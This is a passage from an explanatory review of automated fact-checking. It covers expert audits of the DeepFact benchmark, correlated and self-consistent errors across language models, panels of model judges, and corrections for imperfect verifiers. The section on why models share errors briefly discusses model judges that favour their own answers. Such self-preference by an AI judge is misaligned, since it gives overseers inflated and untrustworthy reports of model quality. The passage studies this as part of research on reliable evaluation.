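5. The verifier receives a score against the new version.

The specialists first labelled the claims by themselves, then audited three verifiers one after another. They knew that each verifier's verdicts and their own contained mistakes, but not how good each verifier was.

| Round | Verifier | Accuracy of labels on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of experts' time |
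|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose web-searching agent, and DeepFact-Eval is a verifier that Huang and colleagues built. The three audits took about half as long as the original labelling. In a simulation that audited a random half of the disputes in each round, accuracy still reached 85.3%.

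Huang and colleagues also report who corrected or misled whom. The figures match the first audit round.

| Expert alone | Verifier | Expert after the audit | Share of known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

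The verifier alone judged 73% of these claims correctly and the experts alone 61%, but together they reached 80%. The experts changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the verifier was right, and kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the verifier was wrong. They were therefore weighing the verifier's arguments and not simply deferring to it.

The expert and the verifier were both wrong on 16 of the 143 claims, and the audit corrected none of these shared errors, which made up more than half of the 28 errors that remained. An ordinary test would not have revealed them, because the label and the verdict matched. Huang and colleagues could count them only because they had planted the errors. The stronger verifiers in later rounds disagreed with some of the wrong labels, which gave the experts a reason to look again.

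It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the verifiers' evidence. The experts returned to the same reports several times, and no comparison group rechecked them without a verifier. The planted errors may also be unusually easy for a program to detect. A verifier that opens both papers can easily detect that someone has swapped their authors, but it may be worse at detecting that a whole field has misread a result.

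### Snippets and whole documents

Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to compare their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, with older ones. VeriScore, SAFE, FactCheck-GPT and FIRE judge a claim mainly from the short snippets that a search returns. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and searches again if it still can't decide. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1, and the researchers counted "refuted" and "insufficient" as one verdict, "unsupported".

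| Verifier | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-Researcher, another web-searching agent | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored slightly higher than any of the four snippet-based verifiers. The verifiers rejected many supported claims because scientific evidence is often spread across a paper, and no single extract contains all of it. Their scores were also lower because they judged each part of a sentence separately, and the whole sentence failed if any part did. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly every supported claim but also about three quarters of the unsupported ones.

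DeepFact-Eval had an advantage because it was the challenger in two of the three audits, and its arguments had already changed some of the labels. This probably doesn't explain all of its lead, since SmolAgents was also a challenger and scored only 68.8%. Reading whole documents also made DeepFact-Eval expensive, at about $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced this to $0.21 but lowered its accuracy to 76.3%.

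Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on datasets whose labels it had not influenced. It matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82% of those in a sample from Wang and colleagues' *Factcheck-Bench*. Huang and colleagues then audited the disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. Because they audited only the disagreements, the estimates could hardly have fallen. The evidence from ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, is more persuasive in one respect, because the experts who rechecked claims saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels, and the experts sided with it on 28 of the 30 disputed claims they rechecked. This is strong evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong, but the experts did not recheck any claims on which DeepFact-Eval and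 the labels agreed.

### What a revisable standard measures

Some disputed labels in these datasets were wrong from the start, while for others newer evidence has given a reason to reconsider them. SciFact labeled the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as "true". The cited study had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its data suggested a higher risk for a rare one, so the label was wrong. Another claim was that medication for attention deficit disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. A 2011 study supported this, so the label was reasonable when annotators chose it. However, later research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

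Revising the label doesn't work for the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. Evidence can establish how many medals China won, but not whether that is remarkable. If a test keeps such a claim and allows challenges, the label may change whenever a new auditor has a different view. Removing these claims makes the test cleaner but also easier than real use, where people will still ask about them. The FDA describes one way to handle medical tests that sometimes give unclear results, which is to calculate the score twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. A researcher could similarly score a verifier twice, counting its answers on ambiguous claims first as all right and then as all wrong. If 9% of claims are ambiguous and the verifier is right about 85% of the others, its score lies between 77% and 86%.

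Labels that can be revised may also drift toward the habits of the verifiers that challenge them. If several verifiers always follow the newest review article and auditors find their arguments convincing, each accepted challenge moves the labels closer to those reviews. The next verifier with the same habit then scores higher without being more accurate. The risk may grow because Huang and colleagues plan to use programs as the main auditors. They tested this by having verifiers audit one another, and the audited labels were always more accurate than those of the verifier under audit. But this result covers only the claims with known answers.

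Huang and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- They keep testing the labels against the hidden claims with known answers.
- Experts re-audit the test once revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, or about 31 of the 621.
- Each version has a public list of changes, and researchers must report which version they used.
- Comparisons over time must use one frozen version, or rescore the old verdicts against the new one.

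The hidden claims would reveal drift that made the labels worse at detecting the planted kinds of error. They might not reveal a shared preference for certain sources. The expert re-audit could reveal such a preference, but only if the experts judge the claims afresh. About a month after the audits, experts relabelled the ordinary claims and matched their earlier verdicts 92.7% of the time. They could see all the verifiers' arguments, so the figure measures consistency better than accuracy. A stronger safeguard would be to give a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones, to experts who had not seen any of the arguments.

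Researchers can also measure separately whether a label follows the test's rules and whether it is true. *CommunityFact* (2026) does this for claims from social media posts, using labels based on the corrective notes that users attach to the posts. Its annotators checked whether each label reflected the note, then judged whether the claim was true, false or impossible to settle at the time. The label matched this second judgement for 90.3% of the audited examples.

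Each label in a revisable test records the verdict that the auditor judges to have the strongest argument so far. A verifier's score is how often it agrees with the labels in one dated version of the test. The score can become a better estimate of accuracy as challengers improve, but only claims with known answers show how often the labels are still wrong. DeepFact's latest version has 143 such claims, and 13 of them have the wrong label.

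## When one model checks another

Huang and colleagues' first audit corrected none of the errors that the expert and the verifier shared. Most automatic fact-checking involves no expert. One language model writes an answer, another checks it, and any error that the two share goes unnoticed. The usefulness of the check therefore depends on how often the verifier makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

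### Asking the same model again

The easiest verifier to use is the model that wrote the answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a program can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match. This self-consistency check detects guesses well. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday may give a different date each time, which shows that it is guessing.

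The check fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model trained entirely on textbooks from before 1956 would keep answering that humans have 48 chromosomes. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question with probability $q$. The probability that eight separate answers all repeat it is $q^8$, which is 0.4% if $q = 0.5$ and 85% if $q = 0.98$. Asking more times only shows more precisely which answer the model gives most often.

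Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's most likely answer and 15 more answers, drawn with some randomness, all had the same meaning. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of errors as models grow.

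Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting wrong answers. One method measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. Given one wrong and one right trivia answer from Llama 3.1 8B, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious 92% of the time if the error was inconsistent, but only 52% of the time if it was self-consistent. Guessing would score 50%. This drop follows almost from the definition, since self-consistent errors don't vary. More surprisingly, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, falling from 90% to 74%.

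Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often unanimous answers to medical questions are wrong. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer eight times each question in four multiple-choice sets.

| Question set | Questions with eight identical answers | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
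| MedXpertQA, expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong, and nothing in the votes distinguished them from the other 646. Agreement was still somewhat informative. When the eight answers differed, the program searched for evidence and asked again, for up to eight rounds. Answers that became unanimous only in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time. Error rates also depend on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model of about the same size, was wrong in 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, and the strongest current models would probably do better.

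A consistent tendency to choose one wrong answer is enough to produce a wrong consensus. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's answers to estimate which wrong options it tended to choose on each question. They then simulated independent draws with those tendencies and compared the result with the rest of the model's answers. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on graduate science questions, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of it. The analysis doesn't show where these tendencies come from.

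### Two models with the same wrong answer

A second model should be a better check if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less comforting figure. It compared 71 models on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of the public leaderboard Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

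The 9.6% and the 60% are compatible because they were measured over different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If the Llama model was wrong on 16% of the questions in the first comparison, and repeated the Qwen model's answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be $0.16 \times 0.6 = 9.6\%$. The Llama model would then catch most errors by answering correctly, but would be a poor check on the questions it got wrong.

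More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company was associated with 2.2 points more. Part of this pattern may come from the questions. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so even unrelated test-takers would not spread their errors evenly. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, two perfect models will give the same answers to those three and both be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which would raise the measured agreement without any shared misconception.

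### Why models share errors

Most developers train on much of the same public text, but this leads to shared errors only in some cases. Two models may guess different dates for a birthday that the text omits, but both are likely to learn a mistake that thousands of pages repeat. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) examined graduate science questions on which four models from different developers had all given the same wrong answer. The models had applied the same convention or shortcut, such as reporting a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default. This is consistent with the errors coming from shared text, but nobody has shown that they do by training otherwise identical models on different text. Tan and colleagues suggest such experiments because the supervised stage of training could also introduce these errors.

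Similar training methods are another likely cause. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture, and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

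Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a verifier of a different design makes different mistakes. Jev, the decision model mentioned earlier, returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. When three ordinary language models judged the items on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. But many of these items involved rating essays and conversations on a scale, with human ratings as the reference. The models may have shared an unstated convention about how strictly to mark, which is a less serious fault than sharing a false belief about the world.

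A verifier may also favour its own answers, or those of models like it. This is hard to establish because a judge that approves its own wrong answer may prefer its own style, or it may be unable to recognise the mistake, in which case it would approve the same answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compared earlier findings of self-preference with a baseline for the judge's general quality. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference measured.

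A model checking another's answers may be unable to recognise a mistake. For *No Free Labels* (2025), researchers corrected the reference answers in an existing test and wrote 160 new questions about business and finance, with answers from human experts. A model's grades matched the experts' significantly better when it could answer the question itself.

An extreme case is a judge that marks every answer by comparing it with its own. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of questions, another model is wrong on 40%, and both are wrong on 15%. Both are then right on 55%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge also accepts wrong answers on 9% of questions, and so reports that the model is right 64% of the time instead of 60%. The same judge would report that a model that is right 95% of the time is right at most 85% of the time, because that model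 is right on at least 15% of questions that the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues used leaderboard models as judges in this way and found that the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

### How often two verifiers accept the same false claim

False agreement means that two verifiers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for its rate. Take a set of false claims. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first verifier accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, let $p_1$ be the share it accepts, and define $E_2$ and $p_2$ in the same way for the second verifier. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement, $FA$. The covariance of the two variables is the average of their product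 minus the product of their averages:

$$\text{Cov}(E_1, E_2) = FA - p_1p_2.$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent verifiers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each verifier accepts 10% of false claims, the formula becomes $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

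| Correlation between errors, $\rho$ | False claims that both accept | Share of the first verifier's errors that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Two independent verifiers would both pass one false claim in a hundred. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they would both pass more than four in a hundred, though the second verifier would still catch over half of the false claims that the first one misses.

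Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. For each model they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. This supports the common advice to choose a verifier from another developer, but the benefit was small. The rate of false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

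Changing families helps so little because it lowers only the second term of the formula, whereas better accuracy lowers both. If the first verifier accepts 10% of false claims, a second verifier from the same family with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36 gives 4.2% false agreement. A second verifier from another family with a correlation of 0.26 but an error rate of 15% gives 4.3%. If both verifiers' error rates fell to 5% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, false agreement would drop to 2.0%.

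Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They combined a classifier that used the answering model's internal activity with one that used a second model's. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the answers, the combined score for detecting self-consistent errors was 83.6 with a small Qwen model as the second model and 84.5 with a small Llama model. With large second models, the scores were 86.9 for Qwen and 87.9 for Llama. Choosing the second model from a different family added about one point at either size, and choosing a larger one added more than three.

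Using a probe to read a model's internal activity, instead of relying on its written answers, didn't make errors more independent either. Language models tend to say yes too often, so Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until each model's answers accepted as many claims as its probe. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

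In these experiments, both models judged fixed claims from existing datasets, without reasoning first. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when a verifier checks claims that another model has written. Those claims are the ones to which the first model assigned the highest probability, and a similar model is likely to assign them a high probability too.

### Finding shared errors without labels

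Calculating false agreement directly requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing this. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true, and ask each verifier about the two separately. A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two verifiers each accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim.

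Suppose two verifiers judge 100 such pairs. In 10 pairs, both accept the false statement, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement. Someone without labels can count these 6 contradictions and conclude that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true statement. Their answers are consistent, so someone without labels can't distinguish these pairs from ones that both verifiers judged correctly.

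The researcher cannot raise this lower bound using the same answers without making a further assumption. If both verifiers accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are the same whether or not 61 is larger than 72. Swapping the true and false labels in every consistent pair would not contradict any observation. Similarly, agreement alone between the museum websites described earlier could not show which set of opening years was right.

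The bound is therefore least useful for verifiers with a settled wrong answer. Suppose two models both have the wrong year, 2002, for Kalai's dissertation. Both answer yes when asked whether Kalai completed it in 2002 and no when asked whether Kalai did *not* complete it then, so the test finds no error. Training a verifier to answer opposite statements consistently makes this worse, because it removes the contradictions without necessarily removing the errors. After correcting for the tendency to answer yes, the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between written answers, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for probes.

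The pairs also have to be real opposites. "Kalai finished in 2002" and "Kalai finished in 2003" don't qualify, because both are false and a verifier would be right to reject both. If a program generates the opposites, a badly formed pair can invalidate the bound.

Even a valid bound gives only a rate and doesn't show which of the claims accepted by both verifiers are false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find these claims from both models' internal activity. Given a true claim and a false one that both verifiers had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Combining the two models gave no advantage over using the better one alone, which again suggests replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one.

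### Nine judges and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine verifiers. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read a short text and a statement, then decided whether the text supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. This is much the same task as marking a claim supported, refuted or insufficient. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used their majority verdict as the reference label.

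To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If $k$ judges' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\right].$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be just as reliable:

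$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of $\bar\phi = 0.391$, so together the judges were equivalent to $n_{\text{eff}} = 9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ only approaches $1/\bar\phi \approx 2.56$ as the number of judges $k$ grows.

| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
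|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On two of the three datasets, the best judge alone beat the panel, because the weaker judges often made the same mistake and outvoted it. A user without labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so the panel may still be the safer choice. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.456 on MNLI. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar, at 0.603.

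On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Some of these errors may be legitimate disagreements with the human majority. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided the annotators most, and such items may have no single correct verdict. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. A shared habit, such as calling a statement a contradiction too readily, could account for many of the other errors. "Contradiction" was the mistaken verdict in about half of the cases where every judge was wrong.

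### When a jury of models works

Liu reached a much more favourable conclusion with a panel of models that solved problems instead of judging answers. One model wrote 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the task was to pick a correct one. Choosing the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and having a single model score the solutions was right 30.0% of the time. Liu then had a panel of models from different developers solve each problem without seeing the 12 solutions or one another's work, and picked the solution that matched the panel's majority answer. This was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible, because the other problems had no correct solution among the 12.

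On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, four models all agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. The errors of Liu's models had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than the 0.391 for Kohli's judges, so Liu's models do not seem to have been more independent.

The difference arises because the correlation measures how strongly two models tend to fail on the same questions, while a vote goes wrong only if they also give the same wrong answer. With a true-or-false question, two wrong answers always match. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers usually differ and the correct one can win with only a few votes. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, with a correlation of 0.47, then by the earlier formula both are wrong on 18.9% of them.

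| Type of question | Chance that two wrong answers match | Questions with the same wrong answer from both |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 100% | 18.9% |
| Four options, as on Helm | 60% | 11.3% |
| Open answer, with wrong answers widely scattered | 5% | 0.9% |

Liu defines the shared-error floor of a panel of $M$ models as the share of questions on which all of them give the same wrong answer. Voting cannot detect these errors because the models all agree. If each model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability $s$, the floor is the probability that all $M$ are wrong, multiplied by $s^M$. With four models, $s^M$ is 0.66 if $s = 0.9$ and 0.0016 if $s = 0.2$.

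As a share of all questions, the measured floor was zero on the AIME problems and 0.4% on MATH-500. It was 3.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and offers up to ten options. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 23% of the time on GPQA and 30% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than Kohli's panel.

Liu attributes the high figure for MMLU-Pro to its format, which he says forces wrong answers to coincide, but the format alone can't explain it. If errors were spread evenly over nine wrong options, four models that were all wrong would choose the same one about once in 700 cases. Tempting wrong options, common misconceptions and mistakes in the answer key probably explain more of it. The kind of question also matters, because a solver can work out a competition answer from the problem, whereas many MMLU-Pro questions depend on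 facts that the models may not have learned.

The two studies also use different baselines. Liu's main comparisons are with repeated answers from one model and with models that score solutions. Kohli compares the panel with its best member. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability, so the studies agree on this point.

Liu's results suggest that fact-checkers should ask open questions. A verifier that reads "Kalai completed the dissertation in 2002" has only a few possible verdicts, and any two verifiers that wrongly accept the claim agree. If a program instead asks several models when Kalai completed it, without mentioning 2002, models that are guessing may name different years, and the program would then mark the claim insufficient. The method should work even better for the dissertation's title, which can be wrong in far more ways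 than the year. It would not help with a common misconception, such as the 48 chromosomes in the old textbooks. Liu tested exam questions and programming problems, so the accuracy may differ for claims about people and events.

### Whether evidence reduces shared error

All the shared errors in Liu's study came from models working without a search engine. A verifier that reads a relevant page doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, so retrieval should remove errors caused by shared gaps in knowledge.

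The medical study tested this on answers that had been unanimous from the start. The program searched for documents that supported other answers, showed them to the model and asked the question eight more times. Across the three main question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The documents caused these changes, since telling the model to consider the opposing case without any documents changed none of the 746 MedQA answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

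Retrieval thus changed wrong answers several times as often as right ones, but left most wrong answers unchanged. With neutral instructions, the documents changed 12.0% of the 100 wrong MedQA answers and 3.6% of the 646 right ones, or about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. A program that always adopted the new answer would therefore have lost more right answers than it could have gained. A change is more useful as a warning, because about a third of the answers that changed had been wrong, compared with 12% of those that didn't. Wang and colleagues combined whether the answer changed with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and let the program decline to answer. It then answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, down from 13.4%.

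Models can also share errors in how they read evidence. Kohli's judges were given all the text they needed, yet their errors were still strongly correlated. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tables, all 13 models switched to the less credible source when its table appeared twice. A panel of those models would have agreed unanimously on the wrong answer whenever the more credible source was right. With retrieval, a model judges whether a passage supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true, and similar models may misjudge that support in similar ways.

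Models misjudge answers less when the evidence states the answer outright. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two open models judged whether 1,770 answers were correct, and a strict program did the same by matching the text against an answer key. One model agreed with the program on 96.6% of the answers and the other on 95.9%. Most of the disagreements were over formatting that the program couldn't read. Leaving out each model's own answers made almost no difference, so there was little sign that the models favored their own work.

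Grading longer answers leaves more room for judgement, but references and rubrics seem to help there too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models by how well their written answers matched those of legal experts. A separate model using a scoring rubric produced nearly the same ranking, and so did human experts who scored the answers blind. A judge that is too generous to every model can still rank them correctly, so this agreement is weaker evidence about individual verdicts.

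Two verifiers that read the library record of Kalai's dissertation only have to distinguish 2001 from 2002, and even quite similar models should manage that. But if both read the same page and the page is wrong, reading it accurately leads both to the same error. The Wikipedia sentence that credited Sajid Nadiadwala with too many awards would mislead any verifier that read it accurately. Using a different model as the second verifier does not fix this. The second verifier also needs a different source, and it has to search without assuming that the claim is true, because a model's expectations affect which pages it finds.

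## Estimating how often a model is wrong

When a model and its verifier make the same error about a claim, the verifier's verdict on that claim is wrong. But a company comparing two models only needs to know what proportion of each model's claims is true, and researchers can estimate that without a complete record of the facts.

### A random sample

Suppose a model has written a million claims. A researcher draws 400 of them at random, and people check each one against whatever evidence settles it, such as a library record or a phone call to the university. If 340 are true, the estimated accuracy is $p = 85\%$, with a 95% margin of error of

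$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The margin of error is largest, at 4.9 percentage points, for a model that is right half the time. The formula doesn't include the total number of claims, so a sample of 400 is as precise for a billion claims as for a million. The researcher has to draw the sample from the model's claims, which a program can list, so a complete list of the world's facts isn't needed. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is therefore false for error rates, because estimating one requires evidence about only 400 claims.

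Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims. At 85% accuracy, a margin of one percentage point would take about 4,900 claims. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, compared with 67 hours for 400 claims.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of claims from the same answer. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists, and compared 1,800 of its verdicts with the known answers. The model got 4.72% wrong. If its errors had been independent, the margin would have been about one percentage point either way. But they clustered on particular questions, and an interval that allowed for this ran from 2.6% to 6.9%, more than twice as wide. A researcher who can check 400 claims is therefore better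 off taking one from each of 400 answers than ten from each of 40.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

A verifier can judge the rest of the million claims with little effort, but the share it accepts isn't the model's accuracy. People commonly report that share anyway, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which gives the example of a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Such a verifier would overstate the accuracy of a model that is right half the time, accepting 60% of its answers, and understate that of a model that is right 95% of the time, accepting 87%.

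Let $\pi$ be the model's true accuracy, $s$ the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and $c$ the share of false claims that it rejects. The claims it accepts are a mixture of true ones and false ones that it missed, so the share it accepts is

$$a = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{a + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

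Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of a model's claims overall. It accepts 98% of true claims but rejects only 50% of false ones. The model's accuracy is then $(0.90 + 0.50 - 1)/(0.98 + 0.50 - 1) = 0.40/0.48 \approx 83\%$. Out of 1,000 claims, about 833 are true and 167 are false. The verifier accepts about 817 of the true ones and 83 of the false ones, or 900 in total.

The correction magnifies errors in its inputs because it divides by $s + c - 1$. Here the divisor is 0.48, so a one-point error in $a$ changes $\pi$ by about two points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows as $1/(s+c-1)^2$. If a verifier accepts true and false claims equally often, $s + c - 1$ is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

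### Why the rates belong to one model

If the verifier had caught 60% of the model's false claims instead of 50%, the same 90% acceptance rate would mean an accuracy of 86%. A researcher who measured $c$ as 0.60 on an older model's mistakes and applied it to a new model whose true value is 0.50 would overestimate the new model's accuracy by about three percentage points, which is often more than the difference between leading models.

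$s$ and $c$ probably change from model to model, because a verifier catches fewer errors from a model whose errors it shares, and a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler. They also depend on the subject. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), five models graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four were more lenient on average than the native-speaker experts, and all five differed more from the experts' grades on culture than on language. One remedy, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), is to let the verifier's error rates differ between kinds of output.

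A verifier can even rank a worse model above a better one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions when a judge grades them against its own answers. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on those 80 and 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Model A therefore scores 95, and B, the better model, scores 90.

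A judge's error rate matters less than whether its errors affect every model equally. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time, with random errors, it ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly. They also showed that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of items can misstate a model's score by $1-r$ in either direction. Without further assumptions, the judge would need to agree with the truth on more than 99% of items for each model to rank two models whose scores differ by two points.

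### Adding a verifier to human labels

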